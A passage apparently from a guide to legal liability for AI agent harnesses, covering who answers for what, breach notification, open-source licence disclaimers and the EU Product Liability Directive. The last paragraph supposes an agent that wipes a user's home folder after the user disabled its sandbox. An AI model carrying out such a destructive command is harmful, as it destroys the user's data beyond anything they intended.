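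| Maintainer | The harness, its defaults and its releases | A manufacturer's duties if the supply is commercial |
| Plugin author | The plugin and its updates | The same duties if the plugin is a commercial product, and criminal charges if the harm was deliberate |
| Employer | Accounts, credentials and company settings | Its customers' data and its contracts with them |
| User | The task, the approvals and any saved rules | Following the employer's policies |

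The customers will normally turn to the employer first, because it held their data. In the EU, data protection law generally gives the employer 72 hours to notify the authority of a breach, whichever program caused it. The employer may then try to recover its losses from the others, and the software licence matters to that claim.

The MIT and Apache-2.0 licences supply the code "as is", without a warranty, and exclude the authors' liability for most losses. Apache-2.0 makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. An employer would therefore struggle to recover its losses from the maintainer of a free tool. A paid contract for the model service may offer more protection, depending on its terms. These disclaimers don't cancel a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the authorities enforce them regardless of what users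 agreed to.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive limits the disclaimers further. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defective product even if they weren't at fault. A missing security update can count as a defect. Companies can't exclude this liability in a licence, but the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

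Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, including the destruction of data they don't use for work. If a commercially supplied agent wiped a user's home folder, the user might claim for family photographs but not for client files. The user would still have to show that the product was defective, which could be difficult if they had turned off the sandbox and the harness had correctly carried out the model's mistaken command.
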